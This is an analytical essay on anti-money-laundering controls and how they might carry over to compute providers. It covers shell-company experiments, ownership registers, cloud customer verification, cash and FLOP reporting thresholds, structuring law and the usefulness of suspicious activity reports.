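Among the firms that replied in the first round, about a quarter asked for certified identification, another quarter asked for an ordinary copy, 22 percent asked for no identification, and the rest refused. (The published percentages do not add up to exactly 100.)

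Firms responded to risk worse than these averages suggest. FATF intends firms to ask more questions of a customer who looks corrupt. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, found that firms replied to such customers less often, but were also less compliant with the rules. Compliance also fell when the customer offered to pay a premium.

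There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Many countries did not regulate the firms, so some firms broke an international standard without breaking any domestic law. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that roughly 70 percent of firms in a follow-up survey did not know the standard existed. Most firms did not reply, and some of these may have been turning away a customer they distrusted. The researchers doubt that this was common, because the rate of outright refusals hardly differed between risky and safe customers.

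Of the 660 replies from American firms, 274, or more than 40 percent, asked for no identification. But 78 percent of the emails to American firms got no answer, so only about 9 percent of all approaches there led to an offer of an untraceable company, close to the world average. Critics who quote only the 40 percent figure are describing customers who have already found a firm willing to reply.

The researchers judged firms by their emails and did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. In an earlier study, however, Sharman followed 45 firms to the last step, and none of them changed its requirements along the way. Allred and colleagues add that the firms they could find through internet searches probably comply more often than firms that keep out of sight.

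Tax havens did best, which is the most encouraging result for defenders of identity checks. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD and 12 in developing countries. Havens had come under heavy pressure from FATF and the United States, and company formation is very important to their economies. Countries with stricter written rules in 2010 also tended to have more compliant firms, although the rules accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. Checks can evidently improve when somebody with power over the firms wants them to. FATF's grades are a poor guide to where this has happened, since Allred and colleagues found that the grades barely predicted how firms behaved.

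The share of non-compliant replies rose slightly in the second round, even though many countries had tightened their ownership rules between the rounds. Findley and colleagues do not put much weight on this, because the industry had changed and they had searched for firms more thoroughly the second time.

Unlike unregulated sellers of companies, banks face inspections and fines, but those tested in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) barely distinguished suspicious customers from harmless-looking ones. The researchers formed real shell companies, some with the marks of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Those marks made little difference to how often the banks replied, how often they offered an account or how well they identified the owners. The amount of money the customer offered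 made just as little difference, so greed is an unlikely explanation, and Findley and colleagues suggest that banks simply follow routines. In 2019, FATF's own executive secretary, David Lewis, described the preventive measures that FATF expects of banks as having "a 100% failure rate".

That claim goes further than the experiment does. A bank that treats all customers alike may be asking all of them for a passport, which would still stop anyone who doesn't have one. The experiment undermines the idea that banks direct their scrutiny at the customers who most need it.

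For a determined customer, the number of sellers matters as much as the average quality of their checks. If each request has an independent 8.7 percent chance of success, someone who writes to 25 firms has about a 90 percent chance of at least one offer, while someone with only five firms to try has a 37 percent chance. Very large AI clusters have few sellers, compared with thousands for company formation.

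### Ownership registers

Governments have tried to make up for weak checks by keeping registers of company owners, which a bank could compare with what the customer says. Britain and the European Union championed public registers in the decade between the two rounds of the experiment. Owners had to declare themselves, but nobody was asking them for proof when Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022. Many entries in the British register were obviously false, including one for a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". Like the bank's form, an unverified register records what the company chose to say.

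The United States went much further in the other direction. Its register was barely a year old when FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report their foreign owners. The Treasury called the reporting requirement burdensome for millions of law-abiding businesses and said ending it would not compromise national security.

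Twenty-one attorneys general challenged the rule in court in October, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sues Trump Administration for Rolling Back Financial Crime Enforcement* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). They have asked the court to halt the deletion, although Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started. For now, an American bank or compute provider learns who owns an American company mainly by asking the company. Because the register existed only briefly, there is also no good evidence on whether it would have caught anyone.

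### Checks on every cloud account

The sharpest criticism of identity checks for cloud computing came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives. The White House had asked it how to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, the problem that Executive Order 13984 was meant to solve. A 2023 draft of the committee's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* found that verifying foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

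Its main reason was that the hackers who worry the government most, such as those working for foreign states, are the best at looking like ordinary American customers. Others could take over the account of someone who had already passed the check, buy through a reseller, or move to a provider outside the United States. The committee's witnesses also expected the rule to create new demand for stolen identities, which might harm the people whose details providers had to collect. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, similarly argued that the people the draft Commerce rule was designed to find would be the most likely to get around it.

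The committee acknowledged that it had little evidence. It had seen no rigorous studies of the trade-offs between different ways of telling foreign abusers from domestic ones, and did not know how common the abuse was. It could find no data for comparing cloud companies with banks, and one government official who spoke to it had no data on whether the checks would be useful. This weakens the critics' case as well as the supporters', since "unlikely to decrease" is an untested judgement, though one made by people who know the industry well.

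The committee also had a stake in its own conclusion. Amazon's chief security officer and Broadcom's chief executive led the work, and staff from Google, Oracle and Microsoft took part. In The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*, a senior official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, especially where customers could abuse the service. The reply would be stronger if officials had offered evidence of their own. Mark Montgomery, who had run a congressional commission on cybersecurity, called the committee's work disappointing. Bryson Bort, the founder of a security company, claimed more modestly that verification adds a step for attackers but doesn't solve the problem.

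The industry also objects that providers would have to verify every customer. Order 13984 covers only foreign customers, but a provider cannot tell quickly and reliably who is foreign. If it asked customers to declare their nationality and verified only those who said they were foreign, a hacker would claim to be American. NSTAC added that a rule aimed only at foreigners gives foreign hackers an extra reason to pose as Americans.

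Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to hackers, and its check catches half of the hackers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent customers to catch 50 hackers. The numbers are invented, but almost any realistic ones would give a similar result, because hackers are such a small share of cloud customers. No provider could investigate every flag very carefully, and the obvious response would be the sort of box-ticking that the experiments found in banks.

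The case for verifying every cloud account is therefore poor. The check would probably stop some careless offenders and might help investigators trace an attack afterwards, but nobody has measured either benefit. The argument that the check is necessary is also weak. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity official in the Obama administration, asked in The Record whether other ways of spotting malicious accounts might achieve the same goal with less expense for companies and less intrusion on privacy. Cloud firms already monitor customers' behavior for fraud and abuse, which works on Americans and foreigners alike and can catch a stolen account long after it has passed the sign-up check. A government that wanted identity checks for everyone would have to show that they add something to this monitoring, and so far none has.

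### Checks on the largest customers

NSTAC was considering hackers, who may need only a modest server for a short time. By contrast, customers who want thousands of AI chips for months are few and, as Egan and Heim noted, usually negotiate with a sales team. The provider can therefore check all of them, American and foreign, without first guessing who is foreign. If there were 200 such customers, a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce two false alarms, and a person could spend a week on each. A stolen account would also be much less useful for renting this many chips, because its owner would probably notice the bill.

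A front company is harder to deal with because it can negotiate like any other business. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged four people, alleging that they used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, to buy advanced Nvidia chips and export them illegally to China through other countries between September 2023 and November 2025. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports the allegation that the company, despite its name, never did any real estate business.

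If these allegations are true, the company existed, it had an American address, and two of the defendants owned and controlled it. A bank-style check could have confirmed all of this and found nothing wrong. An ownership register would probably have listed the right people, and a seller would have had no reason to refuse them. The better clue was that a company calling itself a realtor wanted advanced AI chips. A seller would have noticed this only by asking what the customer did and what the chips were for, which is the part of customer checks that banks appear to do worst.

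Another American company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). Their scheme exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Official approval does not guarantee a genuine customer either. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* described approved buyers with empty offices and unknown addresses. These cases show that fronts can succeed, but not how often, because prosecutors see the schemes that worked for a while and then failed, and nobody counts the would-be buyers whom careful sellers turned away.

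All of these cases involve buying chips, which is riskier for the seller than renting them out. A seller loses control of the hardware once it ships, whereas a compute provider keeps the machines and can cut off a customer whose claims turn out to be false. A mistake at sign-up therefore matters less for rented compute, provided that someone keeps monitoring the customer. Resale weakens this advantage, because a provider that knows its own customer may know nothing about the firms that customer supplies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia.

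The case for checking the largest customers is therefore reasonably good, though it rests more on how these sales work than on any measured result. The check needs to cover where the money comes from, why the customer needs so much compute and who will finally use it, because a company like Janford would have passed a check of identity papers alone. It would also have to apply at every large provider, or customers would go to the one with the weakest checks. Regulators could test the check as the political scientists did, by sending providers invented customers.

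## Reporting thresholds: how they drift and how customers adapt

A compute provider that checks only its largest customers needs a rule for identifying them, and most proposals use a numerical threshold. Banks have had a $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions since 1972. Inflation has since changed which transactions it covers, and customers have learned to stay below it.

### The $10,000 cash report

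Cash deposits or withdrawals of more than $10,000 in a day trigger a threshold report. Financial institutions filed 20.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). They make up about three quarters of all Bank Secrecy Act filings.

Inflation probably explains part of the rise. The US consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 304.7 in 2023, so the equivalent of the original threshold in 2023 was:

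$10,000 × 304.7 ÷ 41.8 ≈ $72,900

GAO's figure is almost the same, $72,880. If prices have since risen by about 3 percent a year, the 2026 equivalent is close to $80,000. The threshold has therefore lost more than 85 percent of its real value, although no official decided to lower it. If it had kept pace with prices, banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65 percent.

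By the end of 2023, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's database to open about 5.4 percent of the 167 million reports that institutions had filed since the start of 2014. This figure could overstate or understate how many reports investigators read, because they can download 5,000 at once without reading any, or read a report's main details in the search results without opening it. Some agencies also search copies in their own systems. When GAO included most of those searches for 2023 alone, it still found that agencies had opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports.

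The size of a transaction is easy to measure, but it is a weak guide to whether a report will be useful to investigators. In 2023 they opened 3.4 percent of the reports on sums above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those on smaller sums. The type of business that filed the report made more difference. Agencies opened almost 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, compared with less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions.

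Most law enforcement agencies nevertheless want to keep the threshold where it is, and 76 percent told GAO that raising it would hurt their ability to fight crime. IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) supports their view by reporting that, among IRS criminal investigations that began solely with a threshold report, roughly 70 percent had a main subject with at least one report below $20,000. But 65 percent of all threshold reports are below $20,000, so we would expect a high share even if small reports had no special value. Such investigations are also rare. GAO found that about 35 IRS cases a year began with a threshold report, while institutions were filing around 20 million reports a year.

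The agencies' better argument is deterrence. Criminals know about the threshold, and avoiding it (known as structuring) forces them into odd deposit patterns that banks can spot and report as suspicious. Institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year in suspicion reports from 2019 to 2023. Deterrence is a good reason to have a threshold, but it does not show that $10,000 is the right one.

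### Proposals to raise it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, and would do the same for the cash reports that car dealers and other businesses file themselves. The new figure would still be less than half of the original threshold adjusted for inflation. A committee sent the bill to the full House in March 2026. In July, the House passed a package of banking bills. The threshold bill's sponsor, Rep. Barry Loudermilk, listed two of the package's provisions as his own in *‘Main Street Capital Access Act’ Passes House with Two Rep. Loudermilk-Sponsored Provisions* (2026), and the threshold increase was not one of them. The Senate's version, U.S. Congress' *STREAMLINE Act*, contains the same increase. BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) lists it as in committee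 since October 2025.

The Treasury could raise the threshold without Congress because it set the figure by regulation. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it. Gacki replied that senior Treasury officials might act, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026), but FinCEN had left the change out of a related rule proposal. Congress had ordered the Treasury to review the threshold by January 2022, but the Treasury had not issued the review by July 2024.

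Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has instead lowered the threshold for certain money services businesses. In March 2025 it ordered them to report cash transactions above $200, and in September it raised that figure to $1,000 (Orrick, *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K*, 2025). A year later it still required reports of transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of Texas and New Mexico (Blankenship, *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, 2026). Setting a lower threshold for one type of business in one region is at least an attempt to match reporting to risk, which is impossible with a single national figure.

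### How structuring became a crime

Many banks ignored the reporting threshold until 1985, so customers had little reason to avoid it. That year the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks. The fine was only $500,000, but the publicity frightened other banks into filing. By 1992 banks were filing 9 million reports a year, more than half of them for $20,000 or less, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993).

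Because banks had to report large deposits, launderers sent couriers from bank to bank with sums just under the $10,000 threshold. Courts disagreed about whether this was illegal, since the duty to report fell on the bank. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up transactions to avoid a report, which is known as structuring. In 1987 the Treasury also required banks to combine a customer's transactions over the day.

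Aggregation made the rule harder to evade but also harder to follow. A bank must combine transactions by the person who carries the cash as well as by the person who owns it, and it cannot know whether a courier will return later the same day. One large bank told GAO that it therefore records couriers' details from $500 upwards, while three others wait until a single transaction passes $10,000. Some combined reports have listed more than 750 parties. Investigators complained that very large reports may mix unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace.

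Prosecutors have also charged people with structuring who had no other crime to hide. Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay $100,000 of his $160,000 debt to a Nevada casino in cash. When the casino explained that it would have to report the payment, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress soon removed that requirement. Prosecutors must now prove that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it, but they don't have to prove that the person knew structuring was illegal or that the money came from a crime.

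The government can also take the money without prosecuting anyone. A 2017 review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, examined a random sample of these civil seizures from 2012 to 2014. The auditors could tell where the money came from in 278 investigations, and in 252 of those (91 percent) they found no evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity. Most of the owners ran cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations. Some were jewellers or scrap dealers who had withdrawn cash to buy stock.

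Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Agents usually seized the account based on the deposit pattern, then interviewed the owner. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that anyone had considered the explanation. Only one owner in the 252 cases contested the seizure until a judge ruled, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

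The 91 percent comes from a sample of civil seizures in which structuring was the main legal basis, so it does not measure the share of all structuring that involves honest money. The sample would have missed many drug cases that prosecutors brought under other laws. TIGTA also thought some of the patterns might point to unproven tax avoidance. Even so, the seizures did not fit the programme's stated purpose of disrupting criminal enterprises. Structuring was easy to find in bank data and quick to punish, while any underlying crime took much longer to prove.

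The tax authority stopped most seizures of lawfully earned money in October 2014. Investigations leading to civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014, which had just ended, to 22 in fiscal 2015. The authority later wrote to owners about reclaiming what they had lost. Congress put the restriction into law in 2019, but only for the tax authority.

### Compute thresholds drift in two directions

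Inflation makes a fixed cash threshold cover more and more ordinary transactions. A fixed FLOP threshold also covers more ordinary training runs over time, and it misses more of the runs it was meant to catch.

As AI companies spend more and chips improve, more training runs pass the threshold. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated this growth in compute for the period since 2010. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016. If compute grows by 4 to 5 times a year, the largest training run grows as much relative to a fixed threshold in about 16 months as prices grew relative to the $10,000 cash threshold in half a century.

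Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, when the largest training run is exactly that size. If both central estimates held, the threshold's effect would change over time as follows.

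| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the original model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with less than a twentieth of the compute and would not have to report it. The largest run would be 91 times the threshold, and many less advanced developers would also have passed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 will exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

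Indexing, the obvious fix for the cash threshold, therefore works only for some purposes. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. They expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a government that wants to know who is working at the frontier. But if a government wants to know who can build a model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will cover more customers each year. A government that wants to know both will need two thresholds, or a measure other than compute.

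### The American limit of 12 million TPP

The BIS rule of November 2026 sets its limit in TPP, which measures how fast chips can work, not how much work they do. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

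The B200, a newer Nvidia chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit. As chips improve, fewer will be needed to reach the limit, so it will cover customers who would once have seemed small.

The limit is already low in terms of training compute. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule ignores how long a cluster runs, so a data centre could need a licence for a customer's short project but not for a slightly smaller cluster that runs all year. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule's aim as stopping Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get round the chip controls. Ignoring running time makes sense for that aim, but the rule would be a poor way to identify the largest training runs.

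BIS counts linked data centres together because an operator could otherwise stay below the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Four sites with 700 H100s each would each be under the limit but together provide more than 44 million TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Cloud companies do much of this to keep their services running, so the definition might join sites that no customer would ever use for a single training run. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to the affected companies. It also sees the aggregation method as a key issue for industry comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027.

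### Customers who stay below the limit

Adding up a customer's use across one operator's data centres does not help when the customer divides work among unrelated providers, because each sees only its own share. Banks likewise combine deposits across their own branches but not with deposits at other banks, and rely on suspicion reports to catch customers who split their cash between banks. Egan and Heim's proposal that compute providers share information about customers would go further than the cash rule. It would also expose the business of many customers who use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or reliability, so the privacy-preserving method Egan and Heim suggested matters.

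Their other answer was to warn customers at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. This gives an honest customer time to complete the checks before losing access, but a dishonest customer would also learn when to stop. Banks already face this problem. Several told GAO that customers who are uneasy about giving personal details sometimes cancel or break up a large transaction, and the bank then has to report them as suspicious. A compute provider could avoid part of the problem by starting the checks when a customer first asks for a large cluster, since the customer would then gain little by stopping at 80 percent.

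Governments might also want to ban customers from splitting their compute use to stay below a reporting threshold, as Congress banned structuring. The seizures that TIGTA reviewed are a reason to define such an offence narrowly. Requiring investigators to show that a customer was hiding a prohibited use, and not merely staying below the threshold, would make the offence harder to enforce but far less likely to punish customers who had done no harm.

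## Suspicion reports: how many are filed and what becomes of them

Suspicion reports are meant to catch what a cash threshold misses, such as a customer who spreads deposits among several banks. Each report should be more useful to an investigator than a threshold report, because someone at the bank has already judged the activity suspicious. That depends on how selective the banks are and whether anyone in government has the time and a reason to read the reports.

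### How many reports firms file

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicion reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, cites a lower FinCEN count of 4.1 million for the calendar year, up 8 percent. The two periods share nine months, so the different dates are unlikely to explain the gap of 700,000. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but both counts are rising.

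The number of reports filed in Britain more than doubled within a decade and then levelled off. It was 381,882 in the year to September 2015, according to the *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Annual Report 2017* from the National Crime Agency, which houses the UK's financial intelligence unit. It peaked at about 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, and was 866,616 in the year to March 2025, according to the agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Britain's 12 or 13 reports per thousand residents is close to the United States' rate of about 14.

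Other countries' figures are harder to compare because reporting duties differ. FIU-the Netherlands' *FIU Annual Review 2017* (2023) recorded about 361,000 reports in 2017, or 21 per thousand residents. But Dutch firms report transactions that are merely unusual, and the financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious.

Banks, building societies and electronic-payment firms filed about 86 percent of the latest British reports. Lawyers and conveyancers filed about 3,400, and estate and letting agents 890. These low numbers may mean that little dirty money passes through these businesses, or that they seldom look for it. When FATF assessed Britain in 2018, it suspected that they seldom looked, and it criticised the low level of reporting in many sectors.

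### From software alert to investigator

The best figures on the early stages come from the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large American banks, which asked 19 of its members about their work in 2017. *Getting to Effectiveness*, the institute's account of the results, reports that the banks' software and staff produced about 16 million alerts and that the banks filed just over 640,000 suspicion reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many alerts lead to a report, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin with a tip from an employee.

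When the review of an alert leads to a report, a compliance officer takes between half an hour and three hours to complete it, according to an early FinCEN estimate. In most cases, the bank sees no further action.

| Stage | What happens next | Share that goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Software alert | An analyst reviews it | All, in principle |
| Human review | The bank closes the alert or files a report | About 4 percent (19 large US banks, 2017) |
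| Filing | The report enters the state's database | All |
| Database | An investigator finds and reads the report | Not established |
| Investigation | An agency contacts the bank about the report | Median of 4 percent, at banks that kept count |

Multiplying the two known rates would suggest that one alert in 625 leads an agency to contact the bank. This estimate is crude because it uses a median across some banks in place of the rate for all reports.

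British law adds a faster route for some reports. An employee who processes money they suspect to be criminal may commit a laundering offence, so the bank can pause the payment and ask the National Crime Agency for consent. The agency then has seven working days to object. It received 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about 7 percent of all reports. The other 93 percent had no such deadline. In 2017–18, the agency refused 1,291 of some 22,600 requests, but later consented to 440 of those it had refused. It also passed 1,101 reports to counter-terrorism police in 2024–25, roughly one in 790.

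### Why a bank reports too much

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, gave the first formal explanation of defensive reporting. In the model, a bank monitors a transaction and estimates how likely it is to be laundering. The bank cannot convey its estimate in detail, so the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

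Let c be the cost of filing a report and p the probability that the customer is guilty. Let F be the fine the bank expects if it fails to report a guilty customer. F is smaller than the fine on paper, because the government may never uncover the crime: a $1 million fine with a 2 percent chance of discovery gives an F of $20,000. The bank files when the expected fine exceeds the cost:

p × F > c, or equivalently p > c/F

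Suppose a report costs $100. If F is $2,000, the bank reports customers it thinks are at least 5 percent likely to be guilty. If F rises to $100,000, that threshold falls to 0.1 percent. The bank then reports more customers because failing to report a guilty one costs it more, even though it is no more suspicious of them than before.

This does harm by making the reports less informative. Suppose 1 percent of transactions are laundering and the bank's checks are right 90 percent of the time, for guilty and innocent transactions alike. A worrying result means an 8.3 percent chance of laundering, and a reassuring result a 0.11 percent chance. If filing a report costs $100, an expected fine between $1,200 and about $89,000 leads the bank to report only the worrying results. The lower limit rises if monitoring is expensive. An investigator who opens one of these reports is about eight times as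 likely to find laundering as one who examines a transaction at random.

When the fine exceeds $89,000, the bank also reports transactions that its monitoring found reassuring. Every transaction now comes with a report, so an investigator who picks one has a 1 percent chance of finding laundering, the same as with no reports. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and later fall back to their starting level. Society is then worse off than if banks had never monitored anybody, because it pays for monitoring and reports that don't help investigators find laundering.

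The model also implies that fines should fall as the crime becomes more serious. The government investigates serious crimes harder and catches more of the banks' failures to report, so a fine of the same size puts more pressure on them to report. Takáts thought the Patriot Act had done the opposite, and suggested lower fines or a fee on each report.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that the government learns only whether the bank filed. A real report contains names, account numbers and an explanation. The model describes an official reviewing each day's reports much better than it describes a detective searching the database for a suspect's name. Each weak report takes up time the official could spend on a strong one, while even a million weak reports about other people barely hinder the detective's search.

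### What the evidence says about crying wolf

The American trends fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year rose by about 20,000 annually in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 annually after 2001. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. FinCEN warned in 2005 that banks were coming to see filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious, and one bank had reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

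Still, this evidence is thin. Federal agents had other priorities after September 2001, and prosecutors can charge the underlying drug deal or fraud instead of the laundering. Takáts called the evidence scattered and claimed only that it was consistent with the model.

In a more careful test, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential Italian data to compare changes in banks' reporting after an inspection with changes at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf theory would suggest.

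The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point, since Italian banks may have been reporting too little. The result does refute the broader claim that any extra pressure on banks produces useless reports. It does not show whether American banks are past that point, and they face far heavier penalties than they did in 2004. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three firms, including TD Bank, in fiscal 2025.

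### What British reports contained

Few outsiders ever see a suspicion report. The Law Commission (2019), which reviews the law of England and Wales, obtained access to 536 requests for consent, covering five full days of filings, and 100 ordinary reports that the financial intelligence unit picked at random. Its staff checked each one against the legal test of suspicion. English courts set that test very low, requiring only a possibility that is "more than fanciful".

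| Finding | Requests for consent (536) | Ordinary reports (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no suspicion, even by the low legal test | 15% | 13% |
| Gave reasonable grounds for suspicion | about 53% | 32% |
| Concerned less than £1,000 | about 22% | 9% |

The quality of the reports varied from day to day. On the first day of the sample, 23 of 105 requests showed no suspicion. In some reports the essential facts were hard to find among irrelevant detail, and in others they were missing.

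The law requires a report whenever somebody is suspicious, with or without good grounds. Most of the reports in the middle row, which make up about half the requests for consent and two thirds of the ordinary reports, were therefore legally required. Only the 13 to 15 percent in the top row look unnecessary, and some of those reporters may have had a suspicion and explained it badly. The results reflect the law's low threshold for reporting at least as much as the banks' conduct.

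The Law Commission also lists a broader range of causes than Takáts does. It includes fear of punishment, which is sharper than in Takáts's model because British employees can be personally prosecuted for failing to report. But reporters also misunderstood their duties and struggled to apply the concept of suspicion, and cutting fines would do little about either problem.

The Law Commission acknowledged that it could not ask the police whether they found these particular reports useful. This is a large gap in the study, because a badly argued report may still contain the phone number that identifies a suspect. Reporters named the crime they suspected in about 64 percent of cases, and 98 percent of those crimes counted as serious.

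### How many reports anyone uses

Critics mostly rely on two figures. One comes from Europol, the EU's police agency. Its *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that only about 10 percent of the reports EU financial intelligence units received were investigated further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006. Britain and the Netherlands accounted for about two thirds of all the reports, so the average depends heavily on their systems. The Dutch system collects reports of unusual transactions, many of which nobody expects to investigate.

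The other figure, the Bank Policy Institute's 4 percent, is the median share of reports that drew inquiries from law enforcement at banks that track such inquiries. Because it is a median across banks, a small bank counted as much as a giant one. It also misses reports that investigators read without needing to contact the bank. A later statement from the institute dropped these qualifications and said that about 4 percent of the 640,000 reports led to any follow-up, which the survey did not establish. The institute represents the firms that bear the cost of reporting, so it has an obvious interest in a low number.

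Banks in the same survey rated about 2.36 million customers high risk. The median bank filed suspicion reports on roughly 6 percent of its high-risk customers and received law enforcement inquiries about 0.3 percent of them. Without the same rates for ordinary customers, these figures can't show whether the risk ratings work.

British figures on outcomes are no more encouraging. Lawyers who specialise in proceeds of crime told the Law Commission that 634,113 reports over 18 months had led to 1,558 refusals of consent and only 36 cases with arrests. The arrest figure covers only refused requests, so it leaves out whatever the other reports contributed. According to FATF, suspicion reports contributed to around 7,900 British money-laundering investigations a year. At the 2017–18 volume, that would be one investigation for every 59 reports, though a single investigation can use many reports.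 Levi concludes that what happens to reports is unclear in every country, and that visible results are often scarcest in the countries that file the most.

Levi nevertheless opposed cutting the number of reports. He and two former senior detectives, Tristram Hicks and Ian Davidson, argued in a joint response to the Law Commission that police had failed to tell banks about their successes. They wrote that it would be better to research and publicise the value of the reports than to "cut them off at source".

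### The case for keeping a searchable database

Defenders of the system say that critics are wrong to judge reports by whether they are followed up immediately, because a report can become useful years later. For example, a report about a small businessman may go unread for three years, until his name comes up in a fraud case and the report leads investigators to an account they didn't know about.

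Agencies use the database heavily, running more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Of these agencies, 464 have access to FinCEN's own search tool. Earlier, GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and found that more than 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Respondents most often found the reports useful for identifying new suspects or expanding an open case. Agencies searched the database in connection with about 133,000 cases in 2018, 31 percent more than in 2014.

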